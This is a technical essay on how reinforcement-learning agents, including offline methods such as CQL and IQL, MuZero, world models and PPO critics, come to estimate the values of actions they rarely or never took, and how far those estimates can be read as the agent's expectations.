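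Random exploration weakens this inference slightly. With three actions and ε = 10%, a robot whose estimate for Right was the highest would still choose another action on one visit in 15. The chance of that happening three times in a row is 1 in 3,375. Under Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1, the inference is much weaker when estimates are close. If the estimates were 10.5 for Right, 10 for Left and far lower for Middle, the robot would still go Left on about 38% of visits.

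Shared parameters and later training weaken the limit further. In a network, the estimate for Right may change between visits, so a limit of 8 last month may not hold today. Even the limit from the latest visit may no longer hold when the robot returns. The DoubleDQN agent of Schaul and colleagues made one update every 16 frames, so if it last saw a state 16,000 frames ago, its network has been updated 1,000 times since. An engineer who wants to use the limit needs the estimates the network gave when it made the choice.

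### A Bayesian learner with the right prior

A Bayesian might object that a sensible learner would not have this bias. Such a learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible true value, and updates it with the data. The robot's decision to abandon Middle adds no information, because it was based on returns the learner has already taken into account. If the prior is right, the estimates are calibrated, meaning that corridors estimated at 8 are worth 8 on average, however the robot chose its trips.

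Suppose the true values of corridors like Middle are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and single trips have a noise variance of 8. The average of two trips then has a noise variance of 4, so the Bayesian robot gives it the same weight as the prior. After returns of 5 and 7, it estimates the value at 8, halfway between their average of 6 and the prior mean of 10. Corridors with this record are worth 8 on average, but about 8% of them, including Middle, are worth more than Left's 10. The robot would abandon those too if it always chose the corridor with the highest estimate.

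This is compatible with the theorem because Nie and colleagues average over the random outcomes of trials for an action with a fixed true value, while calibration averages over the possible true values behind a given estimate. Denrell shows that calibrated estimates can still be lopsided. In a simulation with a prior mean of 0, Bayesian learners took ten more samples after a good start and one more after a bad start. Their estimates averaged 0, as calibration requires, but 53% to 58% of them were negative, depending on the noise. The low estimates were based on less data, so they stayed closer to the prior than the high ones.

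Ordinary Q-learning has no such prior and does not adjust for the number of trials. The robot's learned value of 6 could be an average of two trips or of two hundred, and the value alone doesn't show which.

### The likely sign of the error

An offline agent can inherit the bias against abandoned actions. If it learns from the log of a robot that gave up on Middle, its data include the same two unlucky trips. The table shows the typical direction of the error in each case, for training that does not deliberately lower the values of untaken actions.

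| Learning setting | History of the action | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | taken regularly | small, or too high | the maximum inflates targets |
| Online | tried and abandoned | too low on average | bad luck ends the trials |
| Online | never tried | either sign | initial values and generalisation set the estimate |
| Offline | common in the data | small, or too high | targets can include overestimated actions |
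| Offline | abandoned by the agent that produced the data | too low on average | the data contain that agent's bad luck |
| Offline | missing from the data, with the highest estimate | too high | the maximum favours positive errors |
| Offline | missing from the data, with a lower estimate | either sign | initial values and generalisation set the estimate |

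## Training methods that lower or ignore the values of untaken actions

Suppose engineers retrain the robot on the same 1,000 trips with an offline learning method, and the estimate for Right falls from 14 to −1.5. The robot now makes the better choice and goes Left, but the estimate is still inaccurate, because the right corridor is worth 2. Offline methods are meant to keep the values of actions missing from the data from misleading the agent, and they can do this without making those values accurate. How an engineer should interpret a high or low value therefore depends on the method that produced it.

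### Choosing only among recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which changes only the maximum in the target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), over the actions a′ that the data contain in s′

At the junction, the maximum covers Left and Middle but not Right, so the target for moving forward is 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 12.6. The robot also chooses only among these recorded actions when it acts. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, if actions have no random effects and the data include at least one action from every non-final state that a recorded action leads to. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data. The proof doesn't cover a corridor like Middle, where returns vary from trip to trip.

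None of this uses the estimate for Right, so the engineer could learn nothing about the corridor from it, whether it was high or low.

With continuous actions, a recorded force of 5.0 newtons will almost never recur exactly. The deep version of the method, BCQ, therefore trains one network to generate actions like those in the data and another to adjust them within a small range. The agent takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the data when it generates one candidate and makes no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the range of adjustment grow without limit. BCQ's estimates stayed stable in the Hopper experiments where DDPG's diverged, and BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that had produced the data. It also clearly outperformed an expert demonstrator that chose 30% of its actions at random and added noise to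 the rest.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tests BEAR, a method that keeps the policy close to the data but does not otherwise limit the value network. In each state, the researchers sampled random actions and compared the highest of their estimated values with the estimate for the recorded action. On expert Hopper data, the highest random-action estimate exceeded the recorded action's throughout training, the difference grew, and the policy eventually deteriorated. Taking the highest of several samples favours the random actions somewhat, but conservative Q-learning, the method the paper proposes, generally gave them lower values than the recorded action on the same test.

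### Pushing values down

That method is conservative Q-learning, or CQL. It adds two terms to the usual squared error:

loss = α × ( average Q(s,a) for actions drawn from μ − average Q(s,a) for recorded actions ) + ½ × average ( target − Q(s,a) )²

All the averages are over states in the data. The distribution μ gives more weight to actions with high estimates, so minimising the first term lowers whichever values are high. The second term has a minus sign, so minimising it raises the values of recorded actions. The third is the ordinary training error, and α sets the strength of the first two. A common version replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q(s,a), where the sum is over all actions in the state. This expression is close to the highest estimate when one action's estimate is far above the rest.

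Suppose α is 1, the step size is 0.1, and each update uses the average gradient over the 1,000 trips. The squared error does not include Right, so only the first term changes Right's value. That term always lowers it, but by less as Right's value falls below Left's.

| Updates | Estimate for Right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.5 |

The estimate passes the true value of 2 after about 30,000 updates and keeps falling. Its final value depends on how long the engineers trained the robot, and the calculation used no facts about the corridor. The estimate for Left stays at about 10 because data from 998 trips offset the downward push. Middle has data from only two trips, so its estimate settles at about 4.6, which is further below its true value of 11 than the original estimate of 6.

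After conservative training, Right may have a low value only because it is not in the data. A recorded action that went badly could have the same value, so the engineer would need the log to tell the two cases apart. A high value for Right would suggest that α was too small, or that the network had generalised from similar actions with high returns.

### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's values are lower bounds, but the standard version guarantees this only for the average value of a policy. In a table, each round of training gives

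new Q(s,a) = target − α × ( μ(a|s) / b(a|s) − 1 )

where b(a|s) is the share of the data in state s in which the agent took action a. Suppose the data contain Left 90% of the time and Middle 10%, μ is the policy under evaluation, this policy chooses each half the time, and α is 1. Middle's value falls by 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4. Left's rises by 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44. The policy's average value falls by half of 4 minus half of 0.44, or 1.78.

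This average can't rise, because it is reduced by α times the sum of (μ − b)²/b over the actions, which is never negative and is zero only if the policy matches the data. But Left's value went up, so it may be too high. If α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the policy's average estimated value is guaranteed to be at or below its true value in every state in the data. Without the second term of the loss, the bound would apply to each action separately, but the values would be lower.

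For Right, b is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The derivation assumes the data contain every action in each state, so the theorem doesn't apply to an action that was never tried. Kumar and colleagues extend the result from tables to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

They also compared the predicted value of each method's final policy with its actual discounted return. The table gives the prediction minus the return on three Hopper datasets.

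| Method | Medium-expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the second term | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

Only CQL's predictions were below the actual returns on all three datasets, and it removed errors of millions or more. On the medium data, BEAR's prediction was slightly closer to the actual return. These figures are all for the policy's average value, so they don't show how accurate the estimates were for actions the policy avoided.

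Another of the paper's theorems shows that, with a large enough α, CQL makes the average difference in estimated value between recorded actions and the actions μ favours larger than it would be without the added terms. So if CQL gives Left 10 and Right −1.5, an engineer should not conclude that turning right instead of left would lower the robot's return by 11.5.

### Leaving untaken actions out of training

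Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed untaken actions from training. Their method, IQL, estimates the value of the best recorded action in a state by expectile regression, a variant of least squares. Ordinary least squares fits an average by weighting errors above and below the fitted value m equally, whereas expectile regression gives weight τ to points above m and 1 − τ to points below it.

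Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have an estimate of 10 and half have 6. With τ = 0.5, the fitted value is the average, 8. With τ = 0.9, it solves 0.9 × (10 − m) = 0.1 × (m − 6), which gives 9.6. As τ approaches 1, the fitted value approaches 10. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a state value V(s) to the τ-expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions.
2. Fit Q(s,a) to r + γ · V(s′) by ordinary least squares.

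The second step averages over chance outcomes. If the method applied expectile regression directly to the targets, one trip through Middle on a day without carts could count as evidence that Middle is always clear. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q(s,a) is well above V(s).

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best policy that uses only recorded actions. At practical settings of τ, a rare good action has much less effect on V(s). If 1% of the recorded actions had an estimated value of 10 and the rest had 6, V(s) would be 6.33 at τ = 0.9 and only 8 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 in their maze tasks and 0.7 in locomotion.

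Neither step uses the estimate for Right, and the policy doesn't use it either. IQL doesn't push that estimate down, so it could take any value, and a value of 14 would do no harm. It would do harm if an engineer discarded the learned policy and made the robot take the action with the highest Q-value. Shimizu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, call the value estimates of methods like IQL excessively pessimistic. This can be true of recorded actions, because their values don't account for better options missing from the data, but it doesn't imply that the estimate for Right is low.

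In a small maze, with data from one optimal path and 99 random ones, IQL's values closely matched the true optimal values. A method that evaluated only the behaviour policy gave values that shrank too quickly with distance from the goal. On six datasets from three other mazes, IQL had a total score of 378, against 304 for CQL. The larger of these mazes require an agent to join parts of different recorded paths. On nine locomotion datasets, the total scores were nearly equal, at 692 for IQL and 698 for CQL.

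### Penalising disagreement between critics

Training several critics from different initial weights gives a rough measure of how well the data determine a value. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, extended clipped double Q-learning from two critics to N and used the lowest value in each target. If the critics' values for an action are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

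average of the lowest of N values ≈ m − c × σ

where c grows with N. It is about 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500.

Suppose the critics' values for Right average 14 with a standard deviation of 3, and their values for Left average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With two critics, the lowest value is about 12.2 for Right and 9.9 for Left, so the robot turns right. With ten critics, the lowest values are 9.3 and 9.8, so it turns left. With 500, the lowest value for Right falls to 4.9, even though the engineers have no new information about the corridor.

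A low minimum can come from a low average or a wide spread among the critics' values, so an engineer should look at the average and the spread separately. A high minimum means that every critic gives a high value, which is better evidence than one network's output. But all the critics can generalise wrongly in the same way, as in the earlier example where every set of initial weights led to the same wrong value for a crowded corridor.

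An and colleagues measured the penalty (the critics' average estimate minus their minimum) on HalfCheetah data. With ten critics, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training, and the difference was larger with more critics. On the medium Hopper data, however, they needed 500 critics for stable learning. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding of a very large overestimate with 20 critics on a dataset of that type.

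An and colleagues needed many critics because the critics' values rose and fell together near the recorded actions. If every critic's value is 10 at a recorded force and rises by 2 per newton, every value is 12 at a force one newton higher, so taking the lowest does not reduce the estimate. To a first approximation, the variance of the values at distance k from a recorded action is k² times the variance of the critics' slopes in that direction. An and colleagues therefore added a loss term that makes the slopes differ, which cut the number of critics they needed to as little as a tenth. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes better uncertainty estimates to this diversity. But the extra spread comes partly from the added loss term, so its size does not directly measure the uncertainty left by the data.

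### Normalisation layers

A network's structure can also limit extreme values. Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of a hidden layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a layer of 256 units, the squared outputs then sum to 256, so the vector of outputs has length 16 whatever the input. If the final estimate is a weighted sum of these outputs, it can't exceed 16 times the length of the weight vector, plus a constant. Without normalisation, a typical network's estimate can keep rising linearly as an action moves away from the data.

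The limit applies equally to good and bad actions, and it rises if training makes the weights larger. With a weight vector of length 1 and no constant term, every estimate lies between −16 and 16. That rules out an estimate of 1,000 for Right but allows 14. A moderate value from a normalised network is therefore weak evidence that the action is moderately good. In experiments by Shimizu and colleagues, layer normalisation could not reproduce the benefits of penalising distant actions, although they note that it is widely recognised as effective for unfamiliar inputs.

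### Pessimism about good actions

If Right were really worth 50, the robot trained with CQL would still go Left. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* and several later papers argue that many methods are needlessly pessimistic in this way. An early example, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reports that CQL's scores on two mixed datasets fell as the share of random data rose. This suggests needless pessimism, but the scores may also have fallen because a larger random share leaves a smaller share of expert steps to learn from.

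Shimizu and colleagues lower values only for actions that are far from any recorded action, because networks interpolate better than they extrapolate. They prove, for a linear model, that no estimate then exceeds the true value by more than a small margin, and that the resulting state values can be closer to the truth than CQL's. The proof assumes that estimates near the data are accurate to within the same margin. In practice, they measure distance by how badly a second network reconstructs an action, and count an action as far if its error exceeds the average error on recorded actions. Some recorded actions therefore also count as far, unless all their errors are equal.

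In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) pull the values of unseen actions near the data towards those of their recorded neighbours. They add a little noise to a recorded action and penalise the squared difference between the estimated values of the original and noisy actions. In a double-pendulum task, this gave more accurate values than a method that keeps the policy close to the data. For a robot arm, the value at 5.1 newtons would then come mostly from the value at 5.0, so it would not show which force is better. Right, a separate corridor, has no such neighbour. Yao and colleagues say that learning the values of faraway actions remains an open challenge.

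Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty equal to a multiple of the critics' disagreement, and adjust the multiple during training. They apply an extra penalty only to sampled actions that a model of the data rates as unlikely. Over 15 datasets, their method averaged a score of 84.5, against 66.7 for CQL. This supports the case for milder penalties, but it doesn't show that the learned values are accurate, because an agent can score well with inaccurate values as long as the best action has the highest value.

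Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) show in *Generalization in offline RL* that inaccurate values can still lead to good choices. They study tasks with a symmetry, such as a robot arm that must reach the centre of a circle from a shoulder mounted anywhere on its edge. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions and must then reach the centre from the others. They prove that a very wide network can generalise perfectly from value targets that are far too low, provided that the targets are the same in equivalent positions and the best action's target is sufficiently higher than the rest. In other cases, mildly pessimistic targets that differ between equivalent positions lead to worse choices than extremely pessimistic targets that are the same in them.

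Their simulations agreed with the proofs. With symmetric targets, performance stayed close to optimal even when the pessimism was ten times the largest possible return. With asymmetric targets, it fell as pessimism increased. The proofs and simulations start from ready-made targets, which isolates generalisation from the rest of offline learning. In real training, the data determine which values are lowered. If the log contained right turns at one junction but not the equivalent turns at its mirror image, CQL could give the two very different values because of what was logged.

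In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to separate beneficial unseen actions from harmful ones. Their method, DOSER, adds noise to an action and measures how well a model trained on recorded actions can restore it. If the error is large, DOSER treats the action as unseen and uses a learned model of the environment to predict the next state. It classifies the action as harmful if that state is unfamiliar or has a lower value than the state predicted after the best recorded action. Otherwise, it classifies the action as beneficial.

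Training pulls the value of a harmful action towards the lowest return possible in the task. If rewards are never below −1 and γ = 0.9, that return is −10. A value near −10 for Right would therefore reflect how DOSER had classified the turn, not forecast its return. For a beneficial action, the target is a multiple of the best recorded action's value plus the difference between the values of the two predicted next states. This comparison leaves out the unseen action's immediate reward, so an action with a low immediate reward that leads to a good state could be classified as beneficial. A high value for Right would at least be based on a prediction of where the corridor leads, but would be only as reliable as the model that made the prediction.

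## Learned models and separate value networks

DOSER evaluates an unseen action partly by predicting where it leads, and some agents evaluate every action this way. They learn a model of their environment, predict the consequences of each action, and calculate a value from the predictions. With a good enough model, the robot could estimate the value of Right without ever going down that corridor. But it has to learn the model from the same 1,000 trips, and it didn't go Right on any of them.

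### How MuZero values an action

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent that reached superhuman strength at the three board games without access to their rules. It has three parts:

1. The representation function converts recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
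2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each action, called the policy prior.

The simplest way to value Right is to run the dynamics function once. If the predicted reward is −2, the value of the next hidden state is 10 and γ = 0.9, the estimate for Right is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The engineer would find the same 7 as before, but it would now depend on a predicted reward, state and value, none of which has been tested on a trip. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) likewise notes that, offline, unfamiliar actions affect a model's reward and state predictions as well as its values.

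MuZero looks further ahead with a tree search. Each simulation follows a path of actions through the model until it reaches a new hidden state, then uses the rewards and value it found there to update the estimates along the path. At each step, it takes the action with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the search's current estimate for action a, P(a) is the policy prior for a, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this hidden state, N(a) is the number that then took a, and c is about 1.25. After 50 simulations, the second term for an untried action is about 3 if its prior is one third, but only 0.009 if its prior is 0.1%. The search may therefore never examine an action with a low prior. In one experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned to play well with six simulations per move, which was fewer than the number of available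 actions, so the search could not have valued them all.

Training takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model for a few steps (five in the original work) along the actions the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with their targets:

- the reward, with the reward the agent received;
- the value, with the game's final result or, in Atari, with several steps of real rewards plus a later search estimate;
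- the policy prior, with the share of simulations the search gave each action.

The hidden state does not have to match the real state of the game. For an action the agent did not take, the predicted reward and next state have no training target. The policy prior has a target for every action, but the target for an untaken action comes from the model's own predictions. If the model undervalues Right, the search gives it few simulations, its prior falls, and the next search may give it fewer still. During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior at the start of each search, which works against this loop.

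The survey *World Models* (2026) calls the resulting problem non-identifiability, meaning that several models can fit all the recorded data and still make different predictions about other actions. The robot's two-weight network had the same problem when every trip in its log went Left.

### How accurate MuZero's model is for unlikely actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this in three environments without randomness. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's weights at several points in training. To test a model, they gave it a state and a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with the real one. This test did not use the value network.

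The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were very accurate over one or two steps, but the errors grew steadily over longer sequences, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. In each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. They suggest that the agents' behaviour may have become less varied, leaving the model fewer examples of other behaviour. They measured absolute errors, so the results don't show whether the model rated unlikely sequences too high or too low.

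Many of those sequences would be foolish in any circumstances, so the researchers also tested more sensible behaviour that the model had not seen. They used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. Such errors limit how far planning can improve an agent, because a longer search won't find a good plan that the model undervalues. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

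### Why the policy prior helps

MuZero plays well despite these errors, and He et al. found that the policy prior is part of the reason. They ran the search with the learned prior and with equal probabilities for all actions, each time using both the learned model and a perfect one. In every case, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself.

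| Environment | Learned model, equal probabilities | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | worked to some degree, but far below the perfect model | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | failed completely | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | failed completely | no better than the prior alone |

The random play lasted up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, although training had run the models for only 10 and 5 steps. The length of the predictions may therefore explain some of the failure. But the guided searches used the same random play, so length alone cannot explain why guidance made such a difference in Lunar Lander.

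The prior steers the search towards actions the model predicts well because both learn from the same behaviour. The prior is trained to match the search's choices, and the agent acts on those choices. Actions with a high prior therefore tend to be common in the data, which provides real targets for the model's predictions about them. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller along the paths of a guided search than along those of an unguided one. A MuZero agent can thus choose well among familiar actions while its estimate for an unfamiliar one comes from few simulations and an inaccurate model.

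He and colleagues caution that their conclusions do not transfer directly to other model-based agents, especially those that also train the model to predict observations or to keep its hidden states consistent. They suggest that such training might help models generalise better when data are scarce. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a network that reconstructs the observation from the hidden state, and for Atari a consistency loss as well. The final models generally made larger errors on games from early in training, which had become unfamiliar, than on recent games, so the extra training had not removed the problem. Errors also accumulated more slowly in Go and Gomoku than in Atari. This fits an earlier result of Schrittwieser and colleagues, who found that MuZero's learned model of Go performed as well as a perfect model in searches about 100 times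 longer than those in training, though the learned prior still guided those searches.

### Newer tests of world models

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) directly tested a model's predictions for untaken actions. The task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target. One version of the model trained only on 206 demonstrations. Another also trained on about 6,000 short simulations that started from recorded states and added noise to the recorded actions.

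The two versions were about equally accurate for recorded actions in new demonstrations. For ten steps of random actions, the first misplaced the block by 14.8 pixels and the second by 7.1. The first version's squared error was slightly larger than if it had ignored the actions and predicted the result of doing nothing. The added simulations also improved the ranking of 256 candidate plans, raising its correlation with the plans' true costs from 0.49 to 0.80. *From Word to World* (2025) reports a similar benefit from varied behaviour when language models predict what happens in text-based environments.

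Even the better model overestimated the plans the planner selected, predicting that they would bring the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target when they brought it only 1.2 pixels closer. Maximisation bias applies here too, because the planner picks the best of 256 predictions. Planning's average coverage of the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4% with the added simulations, but simply imitating the demonstrations achieved 78.3%.

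Optimism about unfamiliar actions also appeared in a model that predicts video. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used one to estimate how often a robot arm would complete its tasks, with a vision-language model as the judge of success. The model had trained partly on the behaviour of one control policy, and it underestimated that policy's success in all four groups of tasks. When the researchers added noise to the policy's actions, the model overestimated its success:

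| Policy | True success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, average of the four groups | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Slight noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Moderate noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Heavy noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it rated the slightly noisy policy at least as highly as the original, which in fact succeeded about seven times as often. The difference between the ratings of 0.42 and 0.50 is within the margin of error, so they do not reliably distinguish the two policies.

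A low average error does not guarantee correct comparisons between actions either. Suppose two actions lead to true outcomes of 10 and 12. A model that predicts 15 and 17 has a mean squared error of 25 but gets the difference right. A model that predicts 11.5 and 10.5 has an error of only 2.25 but ranks the actions in the wrong order. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the error shared by all actions from the error in the differences between them. It tested four types of world model on four tasks, comparing 300 action sequences from each starting point. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations, yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the choice of actions more than correcting the shared error did. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on decisions. In a separate study with another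 model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks.

A model that is right on average may still be unable to predict what a different action would have returned on a particular occasion. Suppose a trip Left returned 7 instead of the usual 10 because the floors were wet, and the engineer wants to know what Middle would have returned on that trip. The model's average of 11 for Middle doesn't account for the wet floors. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened is not enough by itself to answer such questions, however much data it is trained on. The paper proposes adding the predicted difference between the actions to the observed result, which gives 7 + (11 − 10) = 8. This is a good approximation if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, but the model must still predict the difference correctly.

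### Critics that value only states

Many actor-critic agents have no estimate for individual actions. Their critic outputs V(s), the average return from state s under the actor's policy, and does not take an action as input. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method for training both game-playing agents and language models, uses such a critic. In its simplest form, it judges an action after the agent has taken it:

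advantage = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

If the advantage is positive, training makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

Suppose the robot's critic values the junction at 10. That number reflects the actor's habit of going Left, and the critic has no separate value for Right. To calculate one, the engineer would need to know the reward for turning right and the state it leads to. If the reward is 0 and the critic values the start of the right-hand corridor at 5, the estimate for Right is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But the robot has never been in that corridor, so the critic's 5 is as untested as a learned action value for Right would be.

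A greedy Q-learning robot would choose Left only if this estimate were no higher than its estimate for Left, but an actor chooses by its own probabilities, so it can choose Left however high this estimate is.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) found a clear disagreement between an actor and its critic. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Across 950 images, the critic's outputs were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

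The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall and lower ones once it had gone through. The actor still kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An agent that followed the critic's values would have stayed at the wall or returned to it.

The agent could never pass the wall during training, so the data had not corrected either network's response to what lay beyond it. The critic's high value at the wall was reasonable in training, because the agent was about to collect the coin there. The two networks' outputs had matched well enough on familiar levels, but the networks generalised differently to a new one. PPO uses the critic to train the actor, but not to choose actions. If a belief must guide action, the critic's output in this test was not a belief of the agent as a whole.

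### Critics for language models

When PPO trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and the reward usually comes at the end. The next state is the old text with the new piece added. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes it possible to calculate an action's value from a critic that values only states. An engineer can add to the text any word the model didn't choose and read the critic's value for the result, without having to predict the next state.

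The critic's value may still be wrong. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, PPO's critics were barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps. They also found that most steps hardly changed the model's probability of solving the problem. Small errors in the critic's values can therefore reverse the order of two options, as with the action gaps in Seaquest.

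Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the usual critic design is part of the problem. A standard, or discriminative, critic outputs a number after a single pass through the network. Such critics were about equally inaccurate at every size they tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They propose a generative critic instead, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the actor's size and average success rate.

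The researchers estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the actor complete it several times and averaging the results. The generative critic picked the better of two candidate steps 71% of the time and the standard critic 60%, compared with 50% by chance. With eight candidates, the figures were 33% and 20%, compared with 12.5% by chance. The researchers then tested both critics on problems increasingly unlike those in training. The table gives the mean squared error on a scale where values run from 0 to 1.

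| Problems | Difference from training | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Math500, easier mathematics | mild | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME24, harder mathematics | moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA, general science | high | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The generative critic's error was 20% lower on familiar problems and 39% to 53% lower on the others. But unfamiliar problems did not always produce larger errors. Both critics were more accurate on AIME24 than on the training distribution, possibly because the actor fails most of these harder problems and values near 0 are easy to predict. The test changed the problems, but the actor still wrote the partial solutions, so the test doesn't show how well either critic would value a step the actor would almost never write.

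Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a much stronger language model than the actor, to estimate the values without special training. Its error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt described the actor. The trained generative critic's error was 0.051. GPT-5 could probably judge whether a step was mathematically sound, but the value of a step also depends on whether this actor would finish the solution.

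## Whether the estimate is an expectation

Researchers often present action values to people as an agent's expectations. The user study in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed participants the path an agent had taken and an alternative. It gave average values of 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down, and described them as the agent's anticipated future rewards. That description may not fit every action value. The 7 that the engineer found for Right could be a number the programmer typed in, a side effect of training on Left, or a conclusion from trips down similar corridors, so it may not mean that the robot expects a return of 7 from turning right.

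### Explanations that use untaken actions

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups methods that explain an agent's choice by its expected outcomes. Some of these methods answer contrastive questions, such as "Why did the robot go Left instead of Right?" Answering them requires information about the rejected action, which the agent may have rarely or never taken.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the difference between the estimates for the best action and a rejected one and divide it among the features of the state. They use Shapley values, a tool from game theory that divides a total according to how much each contributor adds on average. In one square of a small grid, the method attributed a difference of 2 entirely to the coordinate that the best action changes.

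The method's formula uses the two estimates but ignores how often the agent tried the rejected action. Shi and colleagues consider only fully learned policies, and they point out that training also records the rewards of non-optimal actions. Both points are reasonable for a small grid, where an agent can try everything. But their claim that methods based on Q-values overcome the dependency on empirical data is wrong for learned values, because an agent has to learn an action's return from some kind of data. At the junction, the method would divide up an estimated difference of 3 (10 for Left and 7 for Right), when the true difference is 8.

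In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single value with a list of the next N expected rewards and a final entry for all later rewards. The entries add up to the ordinary action value. In the Atari game Seaquest, they compared the lists for firing and for doing nothing. The list for firing showed an expected reward sooner, and the list for doing nothing showed a similar one slightly later, after which the two lists converged.

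This method gives a list of numbers for each action instead of a single number, but its training loss covers only the list for the action the agent took. The list for an untaken action therefore has no targets of its own, and the same is true of an ordinary estimate. Towers and colleagues found that their retrained agents scored about as well as the original DQN agents and gave similar values. This shows agreement with the original agents, which may themselves be wrong about actions they seldom took.

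Another approach is to simulate the alternative. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let a user ask why an agent did not follow a different course, such as going right until it hits a wall and then going up. They add a bonus to the agent's estimates for the actions the user asked about, which produces a policy that mostly follows the user's suggestion. They then run both policies through a model of the environment and describe how the consequences differ.

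If the model is given and correct, the simulated consequences are correct even if the agent has rarely or never taken the rejected action. A learned model may be trained on as little data about that action as the value network, and the method does not check for this. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of whole policies to explanations of single actions. An ordinary action value describes a single deviation, so it cannot explain a whole policy.

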